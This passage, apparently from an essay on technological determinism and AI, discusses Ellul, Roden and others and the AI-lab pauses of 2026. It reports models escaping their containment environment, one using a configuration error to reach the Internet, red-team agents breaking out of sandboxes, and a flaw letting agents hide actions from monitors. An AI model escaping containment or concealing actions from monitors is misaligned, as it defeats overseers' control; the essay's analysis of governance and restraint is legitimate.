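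Elsewhere Ellul protects his theory by how he defines technique. On his account, work that involves a real choice is not technical, and a driver who uses a car badly is not an example of technique, because technique is always the efficient use. According to Heystee, Ellul also grants that some fields stall at times, but treats them as exceptions to the general acceleration. If he excludes enough cases in these ways, a society could refuse many technologies without contradicting his theory.

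### Roden's repair

The philosopher David Roden, in *In and Out of Control*, describes Ellul's theory as a naturalistic alternative to Heidegger's. Ellul and Heidegger both thought that modern technology pushes other values aside, but only Ellul explained this by conditions within society. Sociologists and historians can look for those conditions and their effects.

Roden finds two theories in Ellul. One holds that technique is essentially the pursuit of efficiency, and the other concerns the conditions under which technique becomes autonomous. He criticises the first theory by analysing the idea of efficiency. One difficulty is that a thing can only be efficient relative to some purpose. A slow cargo ship uses little fuel but takes a long time, and engineers cannot calculate whether fuel or time matters more until somebody has said what the ship is for.

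Roden also argues that Ellul's account of technique as autonomous is incompatible with his claim that it has an essence. Techniques can spread and multiply only if people can copy them from one setting to another. A technique that people can copy will serve different purposes in different places, as a spreadsheet serves a charity and a casino, so it is hard to see how it could have one fixed nature. Roden therefore keeps only the account of autonomy. In his version, technical change may reinforce itself and escape control, much as Ellul said, but there are no grounds for thinking that it prescribes any particular values.

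Ellul's fatalism can therefore be separated from his view of what technology does to people. AI might spread regardless of what anyone wanted, while schools could still choose between a tutor that gives answers and one that gives hints. The reverse is also possible and is close to Borgmann's position that devices usually push life in one direction, but people can still decide how many to have. So someone can find the device paradigm convincing without accepting that nobody can stop the spread of devices.

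### Out of control already?

Heystee uses Ellul to argue against Bostrom and campaign groups that warn of a future AI escaping control. He calls something out of control if it works against human interests or purposes and there is no obvious way to make it serve them again. He argues that society already meets this definition because it is organised for efficiency and not for ends that people have chosen. He avoids the word "rogue" because a rogue machine would oppose people, whereas a technological society educates them to want what it provides.

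He thinks those who warn about AI make three mistakes. They look for a particular machine they could confine or switch off, they assume people can still direct how AI develops, and they put the danger in the future. He does not dismiss their fears about superintelligence, but he worries that those fears lead people to believe they are in control for now.

The point about looking for a machine is good, and structural risk researchers would agree with it. The claim that society pursues efficiency *instead of* human ends is weaker. A hospital that reorganises its operating lists to treat more patients is pursuing efficiency to serve an end that people chose long ago. If Heystee replied that technique had also shaped people's wish for treatment, it would be hard to name a wish that counts as their own.

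Heystee also makes a testable claim. He expects calls to pause AI research to fail because the social forces that drive it "do not listen to such calls and arguments". But he adds in a note that, for Ellul, individuals can oppose technique, and enough of them could change society's direction in ways nobody can foresee. So even Ellul was not a complete fatalist. Heystee was writing in 2023, and the events of 2026 tested his expectation.

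### The pauses of 2026

Semafor reported that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. The two-firm game predicts this change, which is the clearest evidence from 2026 that competition weakens restraint.

In a letter signed in July, employees of AI companies asked for preparations to "pace the frontier", meaning to slow the development of the most advanced models if necessary. The letter delayed nothing by itself, but it is evidence that people inside the companies wanted to be able to stop. This counts against the idea that a technological society trains its experts to want only more speed.

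OpenAI did stop, twice. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that in August the company paused training of its most advanced models and moved resources to safety, after an unreleased model had escaped the closed environment meant to contain it. In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, the technology columnist Siegler (2026) compared the mood to a motor race under a yellow flag, when drivers must slow down and may not overtake. He called the comparison imperfect because no formal agreement stopped the companies from overtaking one another.

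OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the Internet. The pause lasted 11 days, by the company's account in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI tested its repairs by having teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and that the agents found previously unknown flaws. Training then resumed. Ellul would have recognised the pattern of using more technology to solve a problem that technology had created.

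A company can therefore stop for days or weeks when its own models alarm it. The pauses are weaker evidence that it would stop for the public's sake, since a firm whose agents break into other people's computers has commercial reasons to fix the fault. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after internal safety tests. By late November it had released Astra 6.2 instead, according to thezvi in *AI #196*. Safety tests stopped one model, but competition, or at least the wish to sell, probably kept the wait for its replacement short.

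Governments gave companies little help in slowing down. At the end of September, the Associated Press reported that President Trump had vowed never to "stifle" AI. But in August the White House had been planning to vet the most advanced models before release, so the government was willing to examine the technology even though it refused to slow it.

Anthropic's delay is the most interesting case because it did not follow an accident. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, had called for a slower pace in September, and he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that commercial incentives could cause a "race to the bottom". On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long and expensive first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*,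 quotes his explanation that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, a six-week delay would cut it nearly in half.

In the two-firm game, a firm with a rival that close should not have done this. But the pause may have set Anthropic back less than it would a firm in the game. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continued and made up for part of the delay. It also reports that Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety work, with more than 100 other employees to follow. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, objects that nobody outside the company saw the original start date or will see the new one. Anthropic also released new versions of its products on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading.

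The same post contains some evidence that the delay was real. Anthropic had mentioned it on 26 October among the risks to investors in the prospectus for its share sale, where a false statement could have legal consequences. The shares rose by about 7 per cent on the day Amodei's essay made the headlines. Index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the essay may have had nothing to do with the rise, but investors did not obviously punish the company for slowing down. If they don't, the payoffs in the real game favour restraint more than the insurers' payoffs do.

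These cases don't settle the third row of the table, because all the companies were close to their rivals and there is no company with a comfortable lead to compare them with. The strict claim that competition prevents *any* restraint is false, but the weaker claim that it keeps restraint short fits all the cases so far. A year-long pause by one leading company while its rivals carried on would count heavily against the weaker claim.

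Even a longer pause would need careful interpretation. *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (Allyn, 2026) reports that some critics think a slowdown among the largest companies would strengthen their position just as others were trying to catch up. If so, the leaders might agree to a joint pause out of self-interest. Competition would then have produced the restraint, and the pause might reduce one danger to the public while increasing the risk that a few companies hold too much power.

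### The case against inevitability

*Is AI Dominance Inevitable?* (Eisikovits, 2024) treats talk of AI's inevitability as the latest form of technological determinism. Employers, universities and armies all hear that AI will shape the future and that they can only learn to use it or fall behind. Eisikovits advises people to notice who is making this argument, because the companies that sell AI gain if everyone believes it. That is a good reason to check the claim, but it doesn't show that the claim is false.

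Eisikovits's best evidence is the smartphone, which people treated as a fact of life for about fifteen years. Then evidence appeared that social media was harming teenagers, especially girls, and school districts across the United States began to ban phones. Some adults went back to flip phones. He concludes that "what seemed fixed turned out to be alterable".

The school phone bans did not remove smartphones from society or stop companies from selling them. The bans are closer to the Amish decision about cars than to a change in the technology. A school that bans phones loses few if any pupils to stricter or laxer rivals, so its choice is easier than an insurer's or an AI company's.

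But the pupils were in something like the insurers' trap. A teenager who gives up her phone loses touch with her friends, but she loses much less if her whole school gives them up too. The school's rule works for the same reason as a charge that applies to both firms. This makes the bans better evidence against fatalism than the adults with flip phones, who acted alone and changed only their own lives.

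The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI with electricity and expect it to transform society over decades, because organisations take much longer to adapt to an invention than engineers take to improve it. They reject the idea that the technology will determine its own future. Such slow change would give hospitals, courts and legislatures many opportunities to set limits.

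This is a strong reply to anyone who expects AI to take over suddenly, but a weaker one to the structural argument, which is about adoption, not invention. The devices Borgmann described also took decades to spread, and the slow pace did not lead people to resist them. Slow change gives people the chance to choose, but they still have to notice that they have a choice.

### Easing off or stopping

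Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that the risks of AI depend on what its builders and governments do, and that it is a mistake to think of building it as rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. But he also thinks that pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states would continue. His view is therefore close to fatalism about whether AI will be built, though not about whether it will go well.

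Critics reply that what Anthropic offered leaves the direction unchanged. Besides the delay, it promised not to use any new leading model to improve its successors for the first 14 days after training. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, had compared the race to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He had likened Amodei's September proposal to slowing down to 50. After the new promise, he writes in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) that he should have said 85, and that the driver needs to stop the car.

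Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The United States is nowhere near that far ahead of China, so he thinks the slowdown needs an international agreement. He would pause research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that the offer was serious. He would resume only if negotiations failed, and then as slowly as the competition allowed.

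Amodei hopes to start a "race to the top", in which a successful company shows that careful practices are possible and others copy them. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that this strategy requires Anthropic to race towards superintelligence, which encourages other companies to race too. If he is right, a six-week delay slows Anthropic in a race that it is also helping to speed up.

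Amodei accepts part of this criticism. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he describes his company's measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments, and that he says self-regulation is not enough because one company that refused to comply could endanger the public. He wants a law that would make every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build the next one. Hours after his essay appeared, OpenAI's leaders proposed flexible limits on how much more intelligent than people an AI system could become. If enforced, such a limit would affect the direction of AI development as well as its speed.

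The critics are right that the pauses of 2026 did not change where the companies were going. The companies said they used the time to improve security and how they trained their models. Heidegger would have called this calculative thinking, since nobody stopped work to ask what it was for. His distinction between calculative and meditative thinking helps separate a pause that makes the next model safer from one that leaves open whether to build it.

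Small first steps can lead further, though. The 1987 Montreal Protocol required industrial countries only to halve their production of the main ozone-destroying chemicals, but three years later governments agreed to end production. This was easier because manufacturers were developing substitutes, and there is no obvious substitute for a more capable AI model. Still, it would have been a mistake to dismiss the original treaty because it left the direction unchanged.

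Fatalism can also help bring about what it predicts. Suppose two AI companies each rate outcomes by both danger and profit. Each rates the outcome at 10 if both pause and 5 if both race. A company that races alone rates it at 8, because its own model endangers it too, and a company that pauses alone rates it at 2. These invented figures differ from the insurers' only in that racing alone is worse than pausing together.

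Each company now does best by doing what it expects the other to do. If it thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that its rival will pause, pausing is worth 6 on average and racing 6.5, so it races. At 70 per cent, pausing is worth 7.6 and racing 7.1, so it pauses. The two options are equal at 60 per cent. Two companies whose managers are convinced that nobody can stop will therefore both race, although both would prefer that both paused, and the outcome will seem to them to confirm their belief. If racing alone were worth 14, as it was for the insurers, their beliefs would make no difference, and only a law or a treaty could make them pause.

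Nobody knows which set of figures is closer to the truth, but in either case a company needs to be able to check what its rivals are doing. According to Fudan University's summary of one report, a single laboratory's pause would achieve much less than a joint one. The report proposes that leading laboratories in several countries stop together, subject to verification. Outsiders have only begun to do such checking. In October two safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, said they had found a flaw in OpenAI's internal system that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from its monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw affecting its working safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.
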